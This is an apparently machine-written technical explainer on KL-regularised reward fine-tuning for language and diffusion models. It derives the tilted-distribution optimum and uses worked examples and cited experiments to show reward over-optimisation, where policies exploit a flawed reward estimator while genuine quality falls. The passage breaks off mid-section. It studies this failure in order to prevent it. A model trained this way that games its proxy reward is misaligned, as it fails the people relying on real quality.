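# KL-regularised reward maximisation for fine-tuning generative models: staged training, stability and the limits of the penalty

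## What is being maximised, and what would the ideal result be?

KL-regularised reward maximisation is a method for fine-tuning generative models, which produce text, images, molecules or other outputs by random sampling. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of data and adjust it so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality, called the reward. They also subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the original model.

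The method is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The same objective can be used to fine-tune diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise step by step. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, applied it to images and biological sequences.

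However, many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book. Whether dropping the penalty is wise depends on what it does. To understand that, we start with the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

### The reference model, the policy and the two rewards

A generative model assigns a probability p(x) to every output x it could produce. For a language model, an output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Running the model draws an output x with probability p(x). For images and other continuous outputs, the only changes are that p(x) is a density and the sums below become integrals.

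Most language models answer a prompt, so strictly speaking there is a separate distribution for each prompt. The formulas here hold prompt by prompt, and training averages them over a collection of prompts. (Papers on language models usually write x for the prompt and y for the answer; here x is always the output.)

Fine-tuning involves two copies of the model, which are usually identical at the start of training. The reference model, p_ref, is frozen. It may be the raw pretrained model or one already fine-tuned on example answers. The policy, p, is the copy whose parameters change during training. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the action is choosing an output.

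There are also two rewards to distinguish. The genuine reward is the quality one wants, such as a reader's considered judgement of a summary or the measured binding strength of a protein. It is expensive to obtain, and training uses far more samples than anyone could label. Engineers therefore train a reward estimator, often called a reward model, on a limited set of labelled examples and use it to score everything else. Uehara and colleagues call the estimator's score the nominal reward and point out that it tends to be accurate only for samples like those in the estimator's training data. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". In every formula below, r(x) is the estimated reward, because nobody can compute the genuine reward at the scale required.

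### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. The log-ratio inside measures how much more probable an output is under p than under q, and the weights p(x) make the whole an average over samples drawn from p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If every output that p produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable under p as under q, the divergence is one nat.

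The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This is Gibbs' inequality, and the derivation below depends on it. The proof uses the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p shows that minus the KL divergence is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), where the sums are over the outputs that p can produce. That difference is at most zero.

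KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. Suppose the reference produces heads and tails equally often, and the policy produces only heads. Averaged over the policy's samples, the log-ratio is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. Averaged over the reference's samples, the divergence is infinite, because half of those samples are tails, to which the policy gives zero probability. If instead the reference produces only heads and the policy produces both equally often, the average over the policy's samples is infinite and the average over the reference's samples is 0.69 nats.

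KL(p || p_ref), which averages over the policy's samples, is usually called reverse KL, and KL(p_ref || p), which averages over the reference's, is called forward KL. Reverse KL is large when the policy produces things the reference would hardly ever produce, but it increases fairly little when the policy stops producing things the reference did produce. Forward KL penalises dropping the reference's outputs more heavily than adding new ones.

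Lambert explains that the direction of KL in a training method depends on where the samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, averages over the data, and its loss is a forward KL from the data to the model plus a constant. Reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own samples, which leads to reverse KL. Textbooks describe forward KL as "mass-covering" (the model must spread out over everything in the data) and reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (the model may settle on a few good regions). Lambert warns that the usual intuition about which of the two causes more forgetting assumes a model with a single peak, while a large language model has many.

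### The objective

The quantity to maximise is

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p || p_ref),

where E_p denotes the average over outputs sampled from the policy and β, a positive number, is the penalty strength. It works as an exchange rate: one nat of divergence costs β points of reward. The idea comes from KL-control, a branch of optimal control theory, which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied to recurrent neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried it over to pretrained language models with a reward learned from human comparisons.

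The penalty does more than one job, and splitting the logarithm shows them separately:

−β KL(p || p_ref) = β E_p[log p_ref(x)] + β H(p).

The term E_p[log p_ref(x)] is high when the policy produces outputs that the reference finds probable. H(p) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its outputs are. If the objective adds only log p_ref(x) to the reward, the best policy is deterministic and always produces the output with the highest combined score. With the entropy term, the best policy stays random. Jaques and colleagues compared both versions.

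Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In one set of experiments, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged continuations of a story only for their style, for instance whether they were "positive and happy". The reference model therefore supplied a part of the task that the reward left out, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of the penalty only as protection against errors in the reward model.

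### Deriving the optimum

Suppose for now that training could reach any distribution, regardless of what a neural network can represent or an algorithm can find. Which p maximises J?

Begin by writing both parts of the objective as a single average over the policy's samples:

J(p) = Σ p(x) [ r(x) − β log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β:

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) [ log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) − r(x)/β ].

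Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / ( p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ).

This already looks like a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the expression in the denominator does not sum to one, so it is not a probability distribution. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, Z = Σ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), and divide by it:

p∗(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

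Now p∗ is a proper distribution (provided Z is finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper limit). Replacing the denominator with Z p∗(x) gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p || p∗).

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can only affect the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, that term is zero when p = p∗ and lowers the score by exactly β KL(p || p∗) for any other policy. The optimal policy is therefore p∗, with a score of β log Z, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to p∗.

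Two divergences are easy to confuse here. KL(p || p_ref) is the penalty, a term deliberately added to the objective, and it measures how far the policy is from the reference. The whole objective can be rewritten as KL(p || p∗), which measures how far the policy is from the ideal result.

The usual name for p∗ is the tilted distribution: the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescaled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who built a training method on this formula, write it with a separate Z for each prompt. They also prove that adding a constant to the reward, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves the optimum unchanged. The reason is visible in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, from which Z cancels:

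p∗(x) / p∗(y) = [ p_ref(x) / p_ref(y) ] × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β ).

The optimum depends only on differences in reward relative to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference model.

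### Large β, small β and outputs the reference never produces

When β is very large, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 for every output, so p∗ is almost the same as the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the exponential magnifies every difference in reward, and p∗ concentrates on the output with the highest estimated reward among those the reference can produce. If several outputs tie, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

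The optimum never leaves the support of the reference, which is the set of outputs to which the reference gives positive probability. If p_ref(x) = 0, then p∗(x) = 0 too, because multiplying zero by exp(r(x)/β) gives zero however large the reward. The objective also rules out such outputs, because a policy that gave one any probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, and no finite reward can make up for that.

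Uehara and colleagues use this to distinguish letting β approach zero from setting it to exactly zero. The first leads to the best-scoring output within the reference's support, while the second removes the penalty and leads to the best-scoring output anywhere, including regions where the estimator has seen no examples and may be badly wrong. The unpenalised optimum also collapses onto its top-scoring outputs. For image models, they describe the result of removing the penalty as pictures with a high nominal score that no longer look natural.

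How much comfort this offers depends on how often the reference probability is really zero. A standard language model computes its next-token probabilities with a function that gives every token in the vocabulary something above zero, so every string of tokens has some positive probability, nonsense included. For such a model the hard boundary excludes very little. What remains is a graded protection, and the ratio formula gives its terms: x becomes more probable than y under the optimum as soon as

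r(x) − r(y) > β log( p_ref(y) / p_ref(x) ).

The reward advantage an output needs to overtake a more common one grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer it is. An output a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of 6.9β, and one a million times rarer needs 13.8β, only twice as much. A reward estimator that occasionally makes large errors can produce advantages of that size.

### A four-output example

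Suppose a model can produce only four outputs, A, B, C and D. The reference gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −1, so C is the best and D the worst. The estimated rewards are correct for A, B and C, but D's is 5, perhaps because unusual answers like D were rare among the labelled examples.

At β = 1, the tilting factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 148.4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.404 and 1.484, which add up to Z = 4.204. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities of 0.119, 0.194, 0.334 and 0.353, so D goes from one sample in a hundred to more than one in three. The table below shows the results for other values of β, with the reverse KL from the reference in the last column.

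| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Mean estimated reward | Mean genuine reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.425 | 0.311 | 0.241 | 0.023 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.316 | 0.075 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.119 | 0.194 | 0.334 | 0.353 | 2.63 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
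| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4.60 |

The mean estimated reward rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. The mean genuine reward rises at first, peaks near β = 2, then falls below its starting value and ends close to the lowest possible value. When estimated reward rises while genuine reward falls, this is called over-optimisation. An engineer who watched only the estimated reward would see steady progress and have no reason to stop at any particular row.

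The table shows exact optima, so better optimisation would not help. The damage comes entirely from the estimator's wrong score for D, an output that the reference produces 1% of the time. With the correct score of −1 for D, the same tilting at β = 1 would give C a probability of 0.52 and D about 0.001, for a mean genuine reward of 1.33.

The penalty prevents the policy that always produces D from being optimal, as it would be under the raw reward alone. At β = 1, that policy would score 5 on estimated reward but incur a penalty of log(1/0.01) = 4.61, leaving 0.39, which is worse than the 0.73 scored by the unchanged model. However, the optimal policy, which scores 1.44, still produces D often.

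The two reward columns diverge as β falls because their means change at different rates. The derivative of the mean estimated reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of r under p∗, which cannot be negative, so this column can only rise. For the mean genuine reward, the derivative is the covariance of the genuine and estimated rewards under p∗. Under the reference that covariance is positive (about 0.52), because most of the variation in reward comes from A, B and C, where the estimator is right. By β = 1 it is about −1.57, because much of the variation now comes from D, where the two rewards disagree. A positive correlation between the two rewards on the reference's own samples therefore guarantees only that the first small step is an improvement, since the distribution on which the correlation matters changes with each step.

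The table also shows that KL divergence is asymmetric. In the last row, the policy almost never produces A, B or C, which made up 99% of the reference's output, yet the reverse KL is only 4.60 nats. It cannot exceed 4.61, however small β becomes. The forward KL in the same row is about 12.5 nats and grows without limit as β goes to zero, because it averages over the reference's samples, nearly all of which are outputs the policy almost never produces.

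### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p∗ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior distribution by multiplying it by the likelihood of some evidence and rescaling. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret p∗ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence that the reward provides about x.

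Their construction assumes that rewards are zero or negative. This loses no generality, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimum. Then exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of some event given x. Suppose r(x) is the log-probability that a text x is inoffensive. At β = 1, p∗ is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This is a sensible goal, since the model should write as it did before, but without the offensive part. The event can also be a hard rule. If its probability is 1 for texts without a swear word and 0 for the rest, the posterior p∗ excludes every text that contains one and keeps the others in their original proportions.

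On this view the KL term needs no separate justification as a safety measure, because it supplies the prior, without which there is nothing to update. At β = 1, the objective J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p || p∗) is the evidence lower bound of variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family.

On this reading, the prior odds of D against A are 1 to 50, and at β = 1 the estimator's scores favour D by a factor of 148. The posterior odds are therefore about 3 to 1 in favour of D, and anyone who trusts the estimator that much should accept them. The penalty strength β expresses how far to trust the estimator. At β = 5, the evidence counts for a fifth of its face value on the log scale. At β = 0.25, the factor exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the fourth power, which treats the scores as if four independent estimators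 had each produced them. In fact there is only one estimator, and its score for D is wrong.

The two descriptions of the optimum are algebraically equivalent, so the algebra alone cannot show that one is truer than the other. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the divergence must account for the success, because maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. Their example of such a method, generative distributional control, minimises a forward KL to its target instead of a reverse one. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) makes the more general claim that RLHF is a special case of matching a model to a target distribution.

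Treating the reward as evidence is the weak point of this interpretation. If r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, exp(r(x)) is a probability, but if r(x) comes from a network trained on people's choices between summaries, calling exp(r(x)) a likelihood is a stipulation. The interpretation also does not determine what β should be. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. It also does not explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

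The reading does separate specifying the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. D's share of the optimum is a failure of the first kind. Reaching the target is difficult in practice because p∗ is easy to write down but hard to sample from. Computing Z means summing over every possible output, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore train a policy towards p∗ instead of sampling from it directly.

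Ziegler and colleagues measured how close KL-regularised training came to the optimum when the reward was known exactly. The reward was a classifier's log-odds that a text was a positive review, and the policy was a language model with 124 million parameters. To estimate the optimum, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β), which applies the tilting formula to samples. After training on 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy still earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make this comparison at larger divergences, because approximating the optimum by sampling took too much computation, but the trained policies' reward continued to rise there.

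## Why does maximising the reward directly go wrong?

Setting β to zero leaves only the average estimated reward, E_p[r(x)], and training on that alone causes three problems. The policy with the highest average reward has no diversity, even if the reward is perfect. Training also moves the policy towards outputs on which the estimator is wrong. The usual training algorithm is so noisy that it can fail to raise even the estimated reward.

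Papers often don't distinguish between these problems. Uehara and colleagues, for example, use "reward collapse" for lost diversity, drift away from the training data and exploitation of an imperfect reward. The distinction matters because the problems have different remedies, and the KL penalty works much better against some than others.

### A perfect reward still removes diversity

The average reward, Σ p(x) r(x), is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from one output to a better one raises it by the same amount per unit, however much has already been moved. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. With a KL penalty, each further increase in an output's probability adds more to the penalty than the one before, so the optimum is the tilted distribution, which spreads probability across outputs.

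Korbak and colleagues distinguish this collapse from other problems in reinforcement learning. Even if training explored perfectly, sampling every possible text equally often, and the reward captured human preferences exactly, the optimal policy would still always produce the same text. They write that in practice the collapse appears as less fluent and less varied output, citing examples from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Those examples are weaker evidence than the argument itself, since real training runs also have imperfect rewards and exploration.

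Whether a single output is a bad result depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. But they argue that a model with a full distribution can represent uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor, while methods that compare many samples do better. The case against a single output is easier to make for open-ended uses, such as when a laboratory wants a varied set of proteins to test. A reward that scores outputs one at a time can't measure variety, because variety is a property of the whole set.

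Rewards that only mark an answer as correct or incorrect give many answers the same score. A model that produces one correct solution to each problem and a model that produces hundreds can both get a perfect average score, so maximising the reward alone does not favour the second. The tilted distribution keeps equally scored answers in the same proportions as the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating the penalised objective as an attempt to match a target distribution, much as Korbak and colleagues do.

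The penalty only protects diversity while differences in reward are small compared with β. Let q be the reference's probability for the best output, and Δ the gap in reward between the best and the second best. The tilting formula implies that the best output receives at least 1 − ε of the probability once

Δ/β ≥ log( (1 − q)(1 − ε) / (qε) ).

If q is 0.1, a gap of about 6.8β is enough to give the best output 99% of the probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar theorem for whole problem-solving strategies and extends it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. With the penalty, collapse is no longer certain but depends on β, so β still has to be chosen well.

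### The estimator is wrong where the policy goes

Uehara and colleagues train their estimator by least squares on a set of labelled examples. Under mild conditions, its mean squared error on outputs like those examples shrinks as the number of examples grows. That guarantee is an average over the distribution that supplied the examples, and fine-tuning changes the distribution. If the examples came from the reference, the error under the policy is

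E_p[(r(x) − g(x))²] = E_ref[ (p(x)/p_ref(x)) (r(x) − g(x))² ],

where g is the genuine reward and E_ref averages over the reference's samples. An output that becomes a hundred times more probable contributes a hundred times more to the error. In the four-output example, the estimator's mean squared error is only 0.36 under the reference, because the badly scored output D is rare. Under a policy that always produces D, it is 36.

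Maximising an estimated reward systematically favours estimation errors, because an output can score highly either because it is good or because its reward is overestimated. The more outputs the policy can reach, the more likely it is that the highest score is partly due to error.

Even as β approaches zero, the penalty confines the search to the reference's support, where the estimator has some chance of being accurate. Setting β to zero from the start removes that restriction. The restriction does not improve diversity, because the model still concentrates on a single output in the limit.

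### An experiment where the genuine reward is known

Most experiments can't measure this error because nobody knows the true reward of the fine-tuned model's outputs. In 2024, Uehara and colleagues were able to measure it using TFBind, a dataset that records how strongly eight-letter DNA sequences bind to a human transcription factor (a protein that controls gene activity). They trained the reference diffusion model on all 65,792 entries, but trained the reward estimator on only half of them so that the estimator would be imperfect. They then fine-tuned the model against the estimator and compared its scores with the true binding values, which none of the methods had been given.

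The paper compared six methods. Two had a KL penalty: PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and the paper's own method, which treats fine-tuning as a control theory problem. Three fine-tuned the model on the estimated reward alone. The last, guidance, leaves the model unchanged and steers each sampling step with a separately trained classifier.

| Method | KL penalty | Mean estimated reward | Mean genuine reward |
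|---|---|---|---|
| All steps updated | No | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Random range of steps updated | No | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Only late steps updated | No | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Guidance | No | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO | Yes | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| KL-regularised control | Yes | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The three unpenalised methods reached the estimator's maximum score of 1, but their genuine reward was much lower. The penalised methods scored just over 0.01 lower on estimated reward and 0.06 to 0.12 higher on genuine reward. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model also produced the same sequence every time, so it lost diversity and exploited the estimator at the same time.

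The two methods that updated only some denoising steps come from earlier work on images. One trains only the steps after a fixed point, here the last fifth of the process, and the other picks the starting point at random in each round of training. Uehara and colleagues report that neither prevents over-optimisation, but they did not test why. The most likely explanation is that both methods limit how the model can change but leave the training objective unchanged. The sequences that the estimator overrates still score highest under that objective. Training only the last fifth of the steps still produced an estimated reward of 1.0, so even those steps gave the model enough freedom to reach these sequences.

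The experiment suggests that the penalty helped by discouraging large shifts in probability, which is a narrower conclusion than that it keeps the model inside the reference's support. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences, so the dataset of 65,792 entries probably covers nearly all of them. The reference learned from the whole dataset, so hardly any sequence can have been outside its support, and the estimator's mistakes must have been mostly inside it.

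The results also don't show that unpenalised training made the DNA worse than before. The reference's mean estimated reward was 0.45, so if the estimator was roughly right on typical sequences, the 0.76 after unpenalised training was a large improvement. The comparison with the control method doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because the unpenalised version also lacked that method's learned starting distribution. PPO with a penalty provides some further evidence that the penalty helped, since it used a different algorithm and also beat every unpenalised method.

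Guidance had the smallest gap of the six between estimated and genuine rewards, only 0.05, although in a related comparison its KL divergence from the reference was 709, against 82 for the control method. A large divergence lets a model exploit the estimator, but how much it does so depends on which outputs it shifts towards.

The damage can be easier to see in images. When Uehara and colleagues removed the penalty from a model they were training for aesthetic scores, the pictures stopped being meaningful by about the tenth round of training, while the score continued to rise. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, produced a similar failure by training on the names of 45 animals with a reward that scored a picture's beauty regardless of the prompt. DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method with no KL term, ended up making similar pictures whatever the animal. Their own method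 did the same with β = 0.1, but with β = 10 it improved the aesthetic score and still drew the right animal. The reward here didn't measure whether the picture matched the prompt, and the reference model made up for that only when the penalty was strong enough.

Staying close to the pretrained model helps only if that model is accurate. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, tested this on a two-dimensional spiral of points. DDPO drifted far from the original data. DPOK, a similar method with a KL penalty, did about as well as their own algorithm when the pretrained model was accurate, and much worse when it was not. Their algorithm penalises distance from the data distribution itself, estimated from samples, so it does not inherit the pretrained model's mistakes.

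### Why the training itself is unstable

The first two problems come from the objective, but the third comes from the algorithm and would remain even if the objective were ideal.

Training can't set the probabilities p(x) directly. It changes the network's parameters, and to know which way to change them it needs the gradient of the average reward. Since ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x),

∇E_p[r(x)] = Σ r(x) ∇p(x) = E_p[ r(x) ∇log p(x) ].

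The right-hand side is an average over the policy's samples, so we can estimate it by sampling. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, draws some outputs, multiplies each one's ∇log p(x) by its reward, averages the results, and moves the parameters in that direction. Outputs with high rewards become more probable. The method doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a person, a program or another network.

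The gradient estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Take a policy that produces A or B with equal probability, controlled by one parameter θ, where p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A has a reward of 10 and B a reward of 11. A sample of A gives a gradient estimate of +5, and a sample of B gives −5.5. The true gradient is their average, −0.25. Half of all samples therefore give an estimate with the wrong sign, and the typical error is about twenty times the size of the true gradient.

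The remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually the average reward. This doesn't bias the estimate, because ∇log p(x) averages to zero over the policy's samples. With a baseline of 10.5, A's reward becomes −0.5 and B's becomes +0.5, so both samples give a gradient estimate of exactly −0.25, with no noise. Real policies have far more than two outputs, so some noise always remains, but a good baseline greatly reduces it.

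A good baseline depends on the prompt. If answers to one prompt usually earn a reward of 10 and answers to another usually earn 1, a shared baseline of 5.5 makes almost every answer to the first prompt look good and almost every answer to the second look bad. The updates then mostly reflect which prompts were sampled.

Sampling from the current policy adds a feedback loop. In ordinary supervised training, a bad update leaves the dataset unchanged, so the next batch can correct it, but in on-policy training the next batch comes from the updated policy. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes how an image model that shifts slightly towards a high-reward region immediately starts to sample from that region more often. The KL term is also an average over the policy's samples, so an output that has become too rare to sample contributes neither a reward nor a penalty to the update. Random noise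 can therefore reduce a policy's diversity even between two equally good outputs, because whichever becomes less likely is sampled less often and has fewer chances to recover.

### Large prompt sets

Deng and colleagues found this instability when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on many prompts. DPOK, which trains an extra network to predict the average reward, had shown promising results on about 200 prompts. DDPO, which records the mean and variance of the reward for each prompt, had been stable on about 400. When they used DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, the model produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes pure noise. On the training prompts, its mean score from HPSv2, a model of human preferences, fell from 0.269 to 0.246. With a different reward model, it did slightly better than the original model on two of the five sets of unseen prompts, but worse on the other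 three and on the training prompts.

This differs from over-optimisation, in which the estimated reward rises. Here training failed to raise the estimated reward it was maximising, so errors in the reward model can't explain the failure.

Deng and colleagues suspect that DDPO's baseline made it unstable. DDPO drew 512 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, so it saw each prompt only about five times. That was too few to estimate a separate average reward for each prompt, so it used one average for all of them. To test this explanation, they turned off the separate averages in a small run with 45 prompts, and DDPO became unstable there too.

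Their alternative, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), replaces the policy gradient with regression. For two outputs x and y from the same prompt, the ratio formula for the optimum becomes, in logarithms,

log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) − log( p(y)/p_ref(y) ) = ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β.

PRDP generates several images for each prompt and trains the policy to make the two sides of the equation equal for every pair of images. It uses the probabilities of the whole denoising process because those of the final images are too hard to compute. Taking the difference between two rewards cancels whatever is common to the prompt, so the method needs no baseline. PRDP trained stably on more than 100,000 prompts, and its HPSv2 score on those prompts rose to 0.318. It also beat the original model on every set of unseen prompts.

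Clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, mattered much more to this stability than the KL penalty. Without clipping, PRDP was unstable even on the small set of prompts. Clipping alone was not enough, because DDPO with clipping was stable on the small set but not on the large one. PRDP also has a KL penalty, which DDPO lacks, but the settings suggest that this penalty barely constrained the policy. In the large run β was 0.000003, so a reward difference of just 0.01 called for a difference of more than 3,000 nats in the log-ratios.

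The result is also weaker evidence about policy gradients in general than it seemed to be in 2024. Methods such as RLOO and GRPO, now common for language models, sample several answers to each prompt and use the group's average reward as the baseline, so they can handle a prompt that appears only once. Deng and colleagues did not test DDPO with such a baseline, and their explanation for its failure suggests that one would have helped.

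### Can an entropy bonus replace the reference?

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a preference for outputs that are probable under the reference. Using the entropy bonus alone would take less compute, because it needs no second model, and it would rule out an optimum with only one output. But the optimum of reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(r(x)/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. This is the tilted distribution with a uniform distribution in place of the reference, so nonsense is as probable as ordinary prose with the same reward. In the four-output example, with a weight of 1, the overrated output D gets 93% of the probability, compared with 35% under a KL penalty of the same strength.

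Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They used RLOO to train Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Some runs subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Others added the entropy bonus, divided by the length of the answer so that the model couldn't increase it just by writing more. A separate language model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

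At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where KL-penalised training works well, the entropy bonus led to rapid over-optimisation in all three models, whatever its weight. Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ made the smallest and largest models stable. The smallest did about as well with a weight of zero, however, so its stability came from the lower learning rate rather than the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six weights, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat the model it started from.

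Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimised ones, which makes it awkward to use as a safeguard. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, and so pulls it back. The entropy bonus gives a larger reward to any output the policy finds improbable, including a strange one, so it does not pull the policy back towards sensible text.

They tested this explanation in two ways. Tightening the clipping range to as little as 10⁻⁴ did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that oversized updates were not the main cause. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised entropy, prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but failed in the 2.8-billion-parameter model at every weight they tried. The entropy term therefore seems to contribute to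 the problem, but removing or reversing it does not reliably solve it.

The evidence has limits, several of which Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge. They ran each configuration once, on a single task, and the link between entropy and over-optimisation is a correlation. The middle-sized model was the least stable, which could be partly chance. The entropy bonus was divided by length and the KL penalty was not, so the two differed in more than the reference. Still, a bad choice of settings would not easily explain why a model failed at all six weights while its KL-penalised counterpart trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

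In flow models, which like diffusion models turn noise into images step by step, an entropy bonus is ineffective for a more basic reason. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that the policy's entropy stays constant during fine-tuning while the variety of its images collapses. Each generation step adds Gaussian noise, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread. The noise schedule fixes that spread in advance, so training changes only the centre. The model can therefore learn to turn every starting point into much the same picture without changing its measured entropy, and a bonus for that entropy adds the same constant to every policy's score.

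## What does training the reward estimator first achieve?

How badly a policy over-optimises depends on where the reward estimator makes its mistakes, which in turn depends on how engineers train it. Most train it before fine-tuning starts and leave it unchanged from then on, although some methods have no separate estimator at all. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect outputs, usually samples from the reference model, and have people or instruments label them.
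2. Fit the estimator to the labels by supervised learning.
3. Freeze the estimator.
4. Fine-tune the policy: draw samples from it, score them with the estimator, subtract the KL penalty, update the policy and repeat.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the first stage, and step 4 is the second. All the information about the genuine reward enters at step 1, so the second stage cannot supply anything the labels missed.

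### Two ways to fit the estimator

When the labels are numbers, such as measured binding strengths, the natural method is regression. Training looks for the estimator r that minimises the squared error over the labelled examples,

Σ ( g(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ) )²,

where g(xᵢ) is the measured value for the i-th output.

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. RLHF labellers therefore usually choose which of several answers to the same prompt they prefer.

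The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every output has a positive strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring x to y is x's share of their combined strength. If we write the strength of x as exp(r(x)), this becomes

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)) ) = σ( r(x) − r(y) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

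−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ).

Suppose the estimator gives a score of 1.2 to the summary a labeller preferred and 0.4 to the one they rejected. The difference is 0.8, so the estimator predicted this choice with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the difference would be −0.8, the predicted probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient with respect to the difference has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a wrongly ranked pair changes the estimator more.

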